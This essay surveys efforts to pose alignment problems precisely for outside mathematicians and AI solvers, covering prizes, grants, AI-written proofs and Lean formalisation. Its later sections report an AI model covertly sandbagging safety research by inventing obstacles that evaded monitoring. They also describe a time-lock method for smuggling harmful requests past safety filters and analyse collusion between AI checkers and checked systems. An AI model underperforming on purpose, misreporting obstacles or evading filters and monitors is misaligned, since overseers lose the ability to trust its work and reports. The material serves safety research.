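4. Solving the questions that already have precise statements achieves little, or even makes things worse.

In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, the commenter TsviBT describes alignment as more of a philosophical and conceptual problem than a mathematical one. Another participant gives the example of counterlogicals, which are claims about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. An AI might need them to consider what would happen if its own program produced an output it provably doesn't produce. Mathematicians can't look for a theory of such claims until somebody decides what properties the theory should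 have, and the participant thinks that decision requires progress in philosophy.

UK AISI replies that there are now many well-defined problems directly relevant to alignment. It thinks the existing ones could keep ten times as many theorists busy, and that people can understand most of them without studying the whole plan for debate. But it admits that many entries on its own list aren't concrete enough to work on. Having many precise problems also doesn't show that they include the most important ones. Somewhat encouragingly, one commenter who doesn't expect debate to work still considered UK AISI's smaller problems broadly useful.

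TsviBT thinks newcomers can't be directed to the important parts because people don't seem inclined to live with a difficult question for years while keeping in mind how big it is. TsviBT isn't certain, and adds "maybe I'm deluded, who could know".

One reply is that finding a definition can itself be a research task. For example, UK AISI asks theorists to define "unexploitable search". When a request has many acceptable answers, a system could choose one that contains a hidden message or a weakness it can use later. UK AISI wants a method that adds randomness to the choice so that the system can't exploit it. The theorist has to work out what kind of randomness would achieve this, but can take most of the surrounding problem as given. The same commenter thinks this approach can work for notions much smaller than alignment as a whole, but doubts that anybody can define larger ones first and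 apply the definitions afterwards.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, makes the strongest claims about talent. Yudkowsky argues that brilliant people in other subjects have often worked where they could quickly tell good results from bad, and may not do as well without that feedback. Paying them $5 million each would not produce great alignment work, in Yudkowsky's view, because they don't know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor their funders can recognise good work. Yudkowsky also thinks the field attracts people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. UK AISI partly agrees, saying that researchers drift towards appealing or tractable questions when they can't tell which are critical.

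This is a good argument against hiring a famous physicist without a precise problem to work on. It is weaker against giving the physicist one, because a proof can be checked without any judgement about alignment. The seeker still needs that judgement to write the problem statement. Yudkowsky also concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading are more likely than others to make important contributions. *AGI Ruin* says that in a world that was going to survive, half the people entering string theory would have moved into alignment and made real progress. So Yudkowsky seems to think that some outsiders could become alignment researchers, though that takes much more than reading a problem statement.

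The worry that solving precise problems could do harm comes from Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow an AI to be released until the problem appears solved. Suppose a company is holding back its system until one legible problem is solved, which will take five years. Researchers have those five years to work on a more obscure problem that could also lead to disaster. If outsiders solve the legible problem in two years, the company will release its system three years earlier, when the obscure problem may still be unsolved.

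Several people questioned whether leaders would wait. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. If leaders release systems regardless, solving a legible problem doesn't make the release earlier and may prevent some harm. Dai also mentions a counterargument associated with Christiano, that work on today's models may be necessary preparation for the harder problems of later ones. Dai questions how strong that connection is and asks whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

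A problem can also be precise without being legible in Dai's sense. The computational no-coincidence conjecture has an exact statement, but few government ministers care whether it is proved. Dai's argument applies to a restated problem only if solving it would reassure someone who decides whether to release an AI. Dai thinks making an obscure problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it, and a clear restatement might help make it legible. But some examples in Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), such as people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, would be hard to restate for any discipline.

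Großmann gives another reason to expect little from solving individual problems. Systems that are each aligned may still cause harm together, through competition or their effects on institutions. If so, solutions to the separate problems might not combine into a solution to the original one, and somebody would also have to study the combination.

Even a disappointing answer can be useful if it reveals an assumption that nobody had noticed. One participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* says that people underestimate partial results and need a better way to check and record them. The trials of debate with human judges revealed such an assumption when they showed that a debater could win by using ambiguous language. Barnes and Christiano could recognise that this defeated the purpose of debate because they knew what the purpose was, but a mathematician who knew only the formal game,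 in which moves have exact meanings, would have had no reason to think about ambiguity.

The critics are therefore most persuasive about problems that a seeker sends out and doesn't follow up on. They have a weaker case against working with outsiders who can question the definitions, but working this way takes up the seeker's time, which may already be scarce. According to a participant in the same discussion, Resolution's learning theory team has stopped taking applications because it has too many.

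### Checks before publishing a problem

A seeker can catch many of these losses before any outsider starts work.

1. **Pretend that the problem is solved.** Write down what you would do with the answer, and list every claim you would still have to defend. If you can't think of anything you would do differently, don't publish the problem yet.
2. **Look for a worthless solution.** Spend a day trying to satisfy the statement without helping with the original problem. A checker that merely tried a few inputs would have satisfied ARC's first version of its conjecture about circuits.
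3. **Say who chooses the difficult cases.** If a capable system might choose them, tell the solver, and say what that system knows about the method.
4. **List the assumptions.** Mark those that are false of real systems. Ask a specialist in the solver's field which other assumptions its members would make without mentioning them.
5. **Test the definitions on easy cases.** The applicant on Manifund plans to include small theorems that should hold if a definition is right. A definition of honesty, for instance, should accept a sincere wrong guess and reject a deliberate lie.
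6. **Protect the wording.** The same applicant would write the definitions and theorem statements by hand, note any differences from the original research, and leave most of the proofs to AI. A program would then check that the finished proof matches the original statement.
7. **Reward objections.** Give solvers someone to contact, and tell them that a good reason to change the problem counts as a result. Someone who discovers in the first week that a definition is wrong may save everyone else a year.

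## What human outsiders and AI systems have done with stated alignment problems

Premise 4 is that capable outsiders will take up alignment problems and solve them. Seekers have tried reviews, prizes and grants since 2016, and have found it easier to attract people than to get solutions. By late 2026 AI systems were solving some of the most precisely stated problems, so seekers may no longer need people from other fields for problems of that kind.

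### Reviews and prizes, 2016 to 2023

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to support MIRI and found its mathematics hard to evaluate. It asked outside academics to review three recent MIRI papers, and published the reviews anonymously. Reviewers could check the theorems, but that didn't settle whether the theorems would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy also consulted its own technical advisers. It summed up the discussion by comparing the work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, but still gave MIRI $500,000.

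A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. One reader's opinion could matter this much because nobody had a test for whether the work was useful. Logical induction is a way of giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Levine explains it as a stock market in which each statement is a stock and its price is its probability. A process slowly reveals which statements are theorems. The prices are good enough if no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits from them.

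In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for ways to train an AI system to report what it knows, as in the example of the stolen diamond. The problem had no formal statement, so ARC's researchers judged the proposals themselves. They looked for a counterexample to each one, a plausible story in which the proposed training produced a system that told people what they would believe anyway.

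ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The problem remained unsolved, but the contest found at least one capable newcomer. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics at Harvard, won $20,000 in the first round and later became an alignment researcher at Anthropic.

When a problem is not stated precisely, more submissions mean more work for whoever posed it. In the antibody contest, a computer scored 654 programs, which left the organisers free to do other things. But ARC had to read every proposal and think of a way to break it, and only a handful of people understood the problem well enough to do this.

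The AI Alignment Awards, which announced their winners in 2023, were essay contests with prizes of up to $100,000. They posed two problems: how to stop a system from learning an unintended goal, as the agent that ran right had done, and how to build an agent that lets people shut it down. Alignment researchers judged the entries. One winner was the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose entry developed the shutdown theorems and the idea of giving agents gaps in their preferences.

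Thornley's entry is probably the best result from any of these early efforts. Other philosophers could criticise the theorems, and researchers could test the idea on simple agents. But Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where people already studied risks to humanity's future. The contest attracted someone with different tools who already thought the subject mattered.

### The Alignment Project's first round

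The Alignment Project funds research that has yet to be done, so its organisers had to judge plans, whereas ARC and the AI Alignment Awards paid for ideas that people had already written down. UK AISI reports that the 800 or more applications came from 42 countries. Its staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usability of the results and the team's ability, then shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, or about one application in 13, with average funding of roughly £450,000 per project.

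Shortlisted applicants worked with UK AISI on their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would help before the final decision. UK AISI also offers grant-holders an experienced alignment researcher to talk to during the project. This involves much more contact than sending a stranger a formula. It gives people from other fields a chance to find out which of their assumptions are wrong, but it takes a lot of UK AISI's time.

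The funded projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. In one of the three that UK AISI describes as examples, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are studying "memory design" as part of their work on incentives. An employer can't make an adviser forget a conversation, but a developer can choose what an AI system remembers, which might offer a new way to shape its behaviour. An economist would be well placed to notice that this changes the usual theory.

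Today's training methods work well, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. In their project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli plan to test a more predictable method at a meaningful scale and find out whether they can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions. The third project belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and it trains the checker to act as little as possible on its own initiative. Bengio was already working on AI safety, so not all of the 60 projects brought in an outsider.

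The grants show that a government fund can attract well-known specialists, but it is too early to count solutions. The fund also hasn't become a regular source of new people. UK AISI had said it would open another round that summer, but later decided that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. Several people who ran the fund have since left to start Resolution.

### Outsiders who found their own problem

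Some of the best outside work started without a prize. In 2025 a group of theorists that included Sarah Ball and the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser studied the filters that AI companies place around their models. A filter is usually a small program that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, or harmful answers before they reach the user. It has to use much less computing power than the model, or it would make each answer too expensive.

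In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this difference in computing power can let an attacker get past the filter. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers designed to keep a message secret until someone has done a certain amount of computation. Suppose the filter can spend one second on each request and the model can spend a minute. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes ten seconds to open. The filter has to decide before it can open the puzzle, but the model has time to open it and answer.

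"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter for some models can tell requests that elicit harmful output from harmless ones. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the answers is intractable. The theorem about requests establishes that vulnerable models exist, but not how easily someone could attack a particular product. It does show that a developer can't always make a model safe with an external filter built without knowledge of how the model works.

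This result needed little translation because the companies had already built a system in which a weak program guards a strong one, and cryptographers have studied contests between parties with unequal computing power for decades. Other outside results also began with something that already existed. The algorithms researchers who explained when a student model beats its teacher started from OpenAI's published experiment, and voting theorists started from the method companies use to train on human feedback. In each case, the specialists recognized a question from their own field. A seeker might therefore benefit from publishing clear descriptions of how AI systems work, as well as lists of problems.

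### Mathematicians in 2026

MIRI hoped in 2013 that mathematicians would enjoy its problems whether or not they thought them important. Levine appeals to a different motive in *Math for AI Safety*, which distinguishes three attitudes that mathematicians can take towards AI. "Artisanal" mathematicians value each proof for its beauty and the understanding it brings, while "industrial" ones use AI to produce proofs faster. Levine hopes to recruit "civic" mathematicians, who choose problems by how much the answers could benefit people.

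This may be a better strategy, given Muehlhauser's impression that people who treated the work as journal material made less progress. A civic mathematician has a reason to ask whether the problem is the right one. But it leaves Levine with fewer mathematicians to recruit, because they have to be both able and worried.

Some researchers from other fields have already moved into alignment. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment, and is now one of Resolution's founders. Levine thanks Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, for conversations that helped inspire the survey. Earlier in 2026, Tsimerman was one of nine mathematicians who wrote a commentary on an AI system's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Levine's list of places to work now includes the Mathematical AI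 Safety Institute (MAISI) alongside ARC, RESI and Resolution.

These moves are good evidence that alignment can attract serious mathematicians, but creating an institute does not itself solve alignment problems. Murfet's case also differs from the proposal because Murfet changed fields and spent years learning about neural networks, which restating a problem was meant to make unnecessary.

### AI systems that write problems

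Levine was writing the survey with several AI models, the first of which began by reading and summarising about 100 papers on AI safety. In July 2026, while Levine was asleep, the AI model Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems for mathematicians. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, check whether each new problem was still open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety.

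The problems that passed became the start of the Math for AI Safety (MAIS) collection. In a note announcing it, Levine says it has more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas and calls it very much a work in progress. Anyone can submit a solution, a correction or a new problem.

While auditing the problem statement about how long FairBot must search for a proof, Sol found a gap in the underlying theorem by Critch. The gap had been in the literature for about seven years, since the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the theorem in 2019. Sol suggested a repair, and Critch posted a corrected hypothesis on 28 July.

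Writing problems used to be slow, expert work, and AI models can now do a lot of it overnight. The three checks differ in difficulty. A model can search the literature to see whether a problem is open, and can often find an undefined term or a trivial solution. It is much harder to judge whether an answer would make a real AI system safer, and "plausible relevance" is a low standard. It is also a lot of work to go through two hundred pages of problems and decide which ones are worth a year of a mathematician's time.

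Mario Brčić maintains the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which collects computer-checked proofs of results related to AI safety and records verdicts on proposed solutions to MAIS problems. Levine's survey gives no tally of these verdicts, so the Atlas's existence is not evidence about how many problems people have solved.

### Two open questions with answers

Two papers from November 2026 show what can happen once someone states a question precisely. One answers a question from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents. Kosoy wants fast methods for predicting the next letter of a sequence that provably make few mistakes. The number of mistakes depends on how simple the sequence is, so the theory needs a measure of simplicity.

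The zipping measure, *Z*, is based on interleaving strings. Zipping takes one character from each string in turn until the next string has none left, so abc, AB and 1234 give aA1bB2c. Repeated zipping can build a very long sequence from a few short pieces, and *Z* is the size of the smallest description that builds a given sequence this way. The copying measure, *A*, is the size of the smallest description that builds the sequence by copying characters from evenly spaced positions to later evenly spaced positions.

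Kosoy has a fast predictor that makes at most about *A* × log *n* mistakes on a sequence of *n* letters. If *A* were never much larger than *Z*, a similar guarantee would hold in terms of *Z*. Kosoy proved that *A* is at most about *n*^(1/3) times *Z* and asked whether anyone could improve that factor.

*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) shows that the correct exponent is 1/4. *A* is never more than 2*n*^(1/4) times *Z*, and for every large enough *n* some sequence nearly reaches that exponent. For a trillion letters, *n*^(1/3) is 10,000 and *n*^(1/4) is 1,000. This is an improvement, but Kosoy needed a factor that grows about as slowly as a power of log *n*. This predictor therefore cannot give a good guarantee, though a different one might.

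AI systems found the proofs. OpenAI's Codex first showed that the exponent had to be at least 1/6 and found an upper bound of about 1/4. Anthropic's Claude Opus then raised the lower bound to match the upper bound. Mayer started, stopped and redirected the work, asked for a better exponent and simpler proofs, and chose which proofs to use. Each company's model reviewed the other's work without seeing its earlier assessments. Codex also audited the full paper four times, and three of those audits found errors, which the agents then corrected. Claude agents translated the paper's own results into Lean, which checked them.

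Mayer works at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which pursues Kosoy's research programme. So one specialist in the field asked the question, another managed the work, and AI systems did the part that the proposal expects outside mathematicians to do. Kosoy had already restated the problem. The systems didn't need an opinion about alignment to work on it, and nobody had to persuade them that it was interesting.

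The other paper answers a question that Critch and two colleagues asked in 2022 about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Both are programs that read their opponent's code. DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limit on its search, defects unless it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a short enough proof that its opponent defects.

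Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settle this with an argument from symmetry.

1. Take any proof about the programs and exchange the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. The result is also a valid proof, of the same length.
2. The same exchange turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's, and CupodBot's into DupocBot's.
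3. Exchanging the words in both programs therefore gives the same match with the players in each other's seats. It must also reverse both players' actions, so the two programs always do opposite things.
4. DupocBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will. It can't cooperate while CupodBot defects.
5. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 1 depends on the proof system, which Critch and colleagues had left partly unspecified. Duclaux and colleagues chose one whose axioms represent the two actions by the numbers 0 and 1 without fixing which is which, so the actions are interchangeable. The question looked precise but still left this choice to the solver, and the answer holds for the system that Duclaux and colleagues chose.

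People designed this project's definitions, statements and structure, and AI agents wrote most of its 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. Some of the team are at EuroSafeAI, an AI safety organisation, so these researchers too already knew the subject.

Duclaux and colleagues also apply the mathematics to the many oversight schemes that use one AI system to check another, which fail if the two collude. In the model, mutual cooperation stands for collusion. The researchers varied how much the programs could learn about each other and found that more information generally led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew very little. They also proved that if each program can change its behaviour without the other being able to tell, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, in which both defect. A developer might therefore make collusion harder by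 limiting what the checker and the checked system know about each other. Duclaux and colleagues cite Bergemann and Morris for the idea of designing what each party knows, which comes from economics.

These papers, and the counterexample an internal OpenAI model found to ARC's plan for estimators, suggest that premise 4 now has an easier version, in which a seeker with an exact mathematical question doesn't need to attract a famous mathematician before work can begin. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the scale now possible: OpenAI gave an internal model roughly 4,000 mathematical problems and in October 2026 published more than 700 manuscripts of proofs.

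### Automated research on a measured task

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a test in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The measure was the performance gap recovered, on which 1 is a perfect score.

Two of Anthropic's researchers first spent seven days working on four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The task was to learn which chatbot responses people prefer, the same kind of task on which OpenAI's original experiments had recovered about a tenth of the gap.

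The comparison isn't quite fair to the researchers, who had fewer working hours and began with existing methods, but the result is still striking. The agents also needed little guidance. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each started from a deliberately vague suggestion. Each had a workspace, and all had access to a shared forum and a server that evaluated their attempts. A precise score can apparently make up for a vague description of the method, as it did for the programmers in the antibody contest.

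The agents solved the problem they were given, with a PGR of 0.97, but they had worked with two small open models and the gain didn't carry over to production. Contest organisers had the same experience with the database of genes and drugs, where entrants greatly improved the score without making the database noticeably better at finding known relationships.

Anthropic concludes that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Somebody has to find measures on which AI agents can improve without merely exploiting the particular data and models, which is the seeker's job. Agents make this job more urgent because they can now do 800 hours of work on a slightly wrong measure in less than a week.

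In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported a broader experiment, with more checks on whether the improvements were real. Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's rules. The best method for reducing deception also worked in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour and on a model four and a half times as large, and it did better than ideas from experienced researchers. These checks only cover failures that people already know how to measure, so they can't show whether a method works against a failure that nobody can measure yet.

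### Resolution's case for theory

Resolution argues that mathematical theory will let researchers automate more of their work, and its founders suggest that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". AI agents can produce ideas much faster than people can judge them, so researchers need good ways to reject the bad ones. They can use experiments, theories that predict the results of experiments, or proofs that a method works under stated assumptions.

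Suppose an experiment lets through one in ten bad ideas, and a theoretical argument does the same. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad idea in a hundred will pass both tests. But if the theorist and the experimenter both rely on the same wrong definition of honesty, for example, the second test may catch almost none of the bad ideas that passed the first.

The founders also don't expect to prove that a neural network is safe. They describe their theories as toy versions of reality, so even a formal proof would need experimental support. They think AI systems have less judgement than the best people about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They plan to bring together experts with that judgement and let each direct a large amount of automated work, much as a successful professor runs a large laboratory. They aren't confident that this will succeed in time, even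 if the AI systems are trying to help.

Resolution wants to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It wants to be this large partly to pay for computing, and partly because AI companies may not share their strongest models with an organisation that lacks good security. A lone mathematician with a clear problem could once expect to work on roughly equal terms with everyone else, but if the best solver is an unreleased model, who can get an answer depends on who has access to that model.

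Resolution intends to hire experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to train those who still need a lot of guidance. Its founders admit this could reduce opportunities for beginners, which they say would be unwelcome because new ideas become more valuable when AI can carry them out. If AI systems take over the well-defined problems that newcomers used to learn on, it may become harder to train the experts the field needs to write such problems.

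### What happens when the task mentions safety

How a task is described can also affect how well an AI system does it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the company's model GPT-6 Astra had quietly done worse on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was described as research to make AI more capable.

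OpenAI's staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and the company's monitoring systems mostly missed this. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference between the two descriptions. The gap in the newer model grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

The obvious response is to leave safety out of the problem statement. MIRI thought in 2013 that it could present many of its problems without mentioning AI, and doing so now might lead AI systems to do more work on them.

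OpenAI reports an association between the drop and the model's ethical doubts, which does not establish that the doubts caused the drop. Some of the tasks, such as teaching a model to avoid being monitored, might trouble a person as well. A model has little to object to in a question about zipped sequences, so the effect may be small or absent for most of the mathematical problems. If the task itself causes the doubts, a capable model may work out the purpose from the code, however the task is described.

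Hiding the purpose also causes a problem unrelated to the model's ethics, because a solver who doesn't know what an answer is for can't point out that the question is wrong. If a model does have a serious objection, the seeker should want to hear it. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been the right response to many of these tasks.

It seems better to state the purpose, tell the model that it may refuse, and test whether the wording matters. A seeker can describe the same task differently to several copies of a model and compare the results. The comparison needs a score that doesn't depend on the description, which is another reason to state the problem precisely. OpenAI's comparison relied on matched tasks and graded items.

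Proof checking gives partial protection against a deceptive model. The model can't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it can deliberately fail to find a true one. Even an honest search can wrongly report that no proof exists. Kang and Kim consider a program that tries a limited number of candidate proofs for each statement and answers "no proof exists" if they all fail. They prove that in any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, this answer will be wrong for infinitely many statements, however well the program chooses candidates. So when an AI system returns no proof, the conjecture may be false or too hard, or the system may not have tried.

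### What proof checking leaves to people

A proof that passes Lean's checker establishes the statement written in the file. Kang and Kim note that developers have had to fix errors in the checker, but these are a much smaller worry than a mistranslated statement. *Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for an AI-written formal statement that Lean accepts but that doesn't mean what the original meant.

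Such mismatches are common even when everybody tries to avoid them. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes a public collection of 2,615 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,029 of them open problems. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read every contribution, but contributors have still had to fix 291 incorrect statements. In at least 83 per cent of these, the informal statement was already accurate and explicit, and the error came from translating it into Lean.

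The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 mistakenly contained an extra assumption. An AI system called Aristotle proved that version without using the assumption, so its proof also settled the intended problem. A proof that used the assumption would also have passed the checker, so people at Formal Conjectures inspect every proof of an open problem by hand.

AI solvers can help find these errors. Firsching and colleagues regularly run automated provers on the whole collection, and the results mostly reveal incorrect statements. If a prover refutes an easy special case known to be true, a definition is wrong. The collection therefore includes many simple facts as tests. These facts and basic results about new definitions make up almost a quarter of its statements. Formalising a problem sometimes improves the original as well. Repeated attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 showed that the published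 question needed several more conditions.

People can also limit how much they have to read. The *Lean Atlas* software separates the definitions that give a theorem its meaning, which a person needs to understand, from those used only in its proof, which the computer can check. In Duclaux and colleagues' project, the meaning of all 159,000 lines depends on ten definitions and a library of mathematical logic. Mayer compared the Lean definitions and the three main results with the paper's text and left the line-by-line checking to the computer.

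A specialist can check whether ten definitions about programs and proofs are right. Erdős's problems also have published statements to compare with the Lean versions, but no such reference exists for a definition of honesty. A reviewer can confirm that the Lean definition matches the English one, but both may leave out a way of misleading people that nobody has thought of.

This is especially worrying if the system that writes the definition has a reason to get it wrong. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* proposes testing how well people can spot formal statements written to deceive them, with and without help from AI. It also suggests a safer order of work when an AI system reports a mathematical discovery. The system first describes the result in ordinary language, then a person writes the formal statement by hand before asking an AI system to prove it.

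## Which parts of alignment suit outside solvers

Preparing a problem statement takes an expert's time, so a seeker can prepare only a few and must choose them carefully. Premise 5 is that researchers can separate out enough of alignment for outside help to matter. Whether this is true depends on how tightly the parts are connected and how useful a solution to one part is while the others remain unsolved.

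### Cutting a problem into parts

Unlike decomposition, abstraction doesn't split a problem into parts. In the tiling puzzle, a seeker could abstract the problem by removing the spots from the dominoes, or decompose it by sawing the board in two and giving each half to a different person. The organisers of the contest to speed up the genetics program PLINK both abstracted and decomposed their problem.

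Cutting a problem into parts can make it unsolvable, even when the problem is a small puzzle. Suppose a seeker wants to cover a board of three rows and six columns with dominoes, which is easy to do. The seeker cuts the board down the middle and gives each half to a different solver. Each half has nine squares and a domino covers two, so both solvers correctly report that their task is impossible. Every solution to the original board needs a domino that crosses the cut.

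The seeker can repair the division by requiring one domino to cross the cut in the top row. Each solver then has eight squares left, which four dominoes can cover. But if the domino has to cross in the middle row instead, each solver is left with five squares of one colour and three of the other, and both tasks are impossible again. To choose a good rule, the seeker has to understand the puzzle fairly well before anyone starts on the parts.

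Management researchers have studied which problems an organisation should solve itself and which it can give to outsiders. *Closed or open innovation?* (Felin and Zenger, 2014) compares four open arrangements (markets, partnerships, contests and communities of users) with two closed ones, in which either a manager decides or colleagues reach a consensus. The arrangements differ in how people share knowledge, how they are rewarded and who owns the result, and the paper argues that the right choice depends on the type of problem.

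In a simple contest, the seeker publishes a problem statement and solvers send back answers. This is enough if each solver can finish without knowing what the others are doing. If their choices affect each other, they need to talk, which is easier in a partnership or a single team. A contest is more useful when the seeker doesn't know who has the necessary knowledge, because anyone can respond. *Problem Types and Open Innovation Governance Modes* (Bagherzadeh, Gurca and Brunswicker, 2022) lists both complexity and how hidden the knowledge is among the attributes that distinguish projects.

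These attributes can favour opposite choices. A problem may have closely connected parts, which favours keeping it in-house, and also need an idea from someone the seeker has never heard of, which favours opening it to outsiders. The rule "keep complex problems in-house" is therefore too simple. In *Why Do Experts Solve Complex Problems Using Open Innovation?*, Lee, Fong and colleagues examine cases from the American drug industry that don't fit it. Alignment probably has both attributes, which may be why people who know it well disagree so much about using outside solvers.

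A seeker who divides a problem must decide how finely to divide it. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) simulated this choice and found that too many divisions made a system's design unstable, while too few led to less searching and to settling early on an inferior design.

### One robotic arm, seventeen contests

A field experiment with NASA tested the effects of dividing a real engineering problem. The problem was to design an arm for Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The arm had to unfold, grip a handrail, turn the robot to point its camera, and let go. NASA's engineers were already designing one, so there was an expert solution to compare with.

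*Linking solver characteristics, solving processes and solution attributes* (Szajnfarber, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) describes putting the same problem to the public in five ways. The researchers ran 17 contests between May 2018 and May 2019 on Freelancer.com, a website where people compete for paid work.

| Division of the arm | Contests | Prizes | Entries | Fully detailed entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
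| None | 1 | $5,000 | 27 | 11 |
| At the wrist, into arm and hand | 2 | $1,500 and $4,000 | 26 | 8 |
| Below the shoulder | 2 | $1,500 and $4,000 | 30 | 9 |
| By discipline (mechanics, electronics, software) | 4 | $500 to $4,000 | 47 | 20 |
| Into small functions, such as a clamp or a non-slip surface | 8 | $250 to $500 | 133 | 80 |

Of the 16,249 potential solvers the researchers tracked, 6,219 started on a problem and 147 submitted something. Three early winners came from South Africa, the Philippines and India, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Nasa turns to freelancers to design a robotic arm* (2018).

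The whole arm drew more entries than any single part, so dividing the problem wasn't necessary to attract people. *Towards a solver-aware systems architecting framework* attributes to Felin and Zenger, among others, the view that crowds are unlikely to solve whole complex problems, and this result is some evidence against that view. But the whole arm also had the largest prize and the longest deadline, and entrants submitted designs on paper, not working arms.

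Of the entries for the small functions, 60 per cent were fully detailed, compared with 41 per cent for the whole arm. But a clamp has fewer details to specify than an arm, so this doesn't show that the small contests produced better engineering. Dharmarajan (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Guidelines for Solver-Aware System Architecting (SASA)*, compared the designs with NASA's own to assess their novelty. This early analysis found no simple relation between task size and novelty.

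The experiment gives clearer evidence of the work that dividing a problem creates for the seeker. Szajnfarber and colleagues first had to write down rules that space engineers take for granted, such as limits on debris and on materials that give off gas. They also simplified the shape of the connection to Astrobee so that entrants wouldn't need expensive design software. When they divided the arm at the wrist, they had to specify a new plate to join the pieces, with connectors for power and data. They then evaluated 211 designs, spending an average of a day on each.

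*When Decomposition Increases Complexity* (Mukherjee, Hennig and colleagues, 2021) used the same experiment to show that completely separating the parts can make the whole design substantially more complex. Somebody has to create the connections between parts and decide which part performs each function. A later paper from the group adds the knock-on effects of those decisions as another source of complexity. Dividing a problem may well make each solver's task simpler, but it leaves more work for the person who has to put the pieces together.

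### Matching the parts to the solvers

The best way to divide a problem may also depend on who will solve it. Szajnfarber, Topcu and Lifshitz-Assaf explored this with a simulation of golf, which has connected parts because each stroke starts where the last one ended. They compared three kinds of player:

- a professional, who is good at everything
- a specialist who hits very long first shots but is otherwise no better than an amateur
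- a tournament of 100 amateurs, from which the organisers keep only the best result.

One player can play a whole golf hole, or different players can take different stages. The simulation covered 48 combinations of players and ways to divide the hole. Professionals did best when the same player took both the first shot and the approach, because that player could place the first shot to suit the next one. Amateurs did best when they competed in one tournament for the first shot and another for the rest of the hole.

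The amateurs' result comes from selection. Suppose each amateur hits an excellent stroke one time in 20. If 100 amateurs each take one stroke, the chance that at least one stroke is excellent is over 99 per cent. If the task needs two excellent strokes in a row from the same player, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to about 22 per cent, and for three it is about 1 per cent. Large crowds are therefore most useful when the seeker can pick out good work after each short step. But every extra step needs another hand-off, and a simple rule for choosing which ball to pass on can waste strokes.

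Even 10,000 amateurs couldn't match the professional on the undivided problem. When the problem was divided, however, a specialist followed by an amateur tournament beat the professional's score by 29 per cent, at lower cost. Most combinations were less successful, and 51 per cent were worse than the professional on every measure. So dividing a problem without considering who will solve each part is quite likely to make the results worse.

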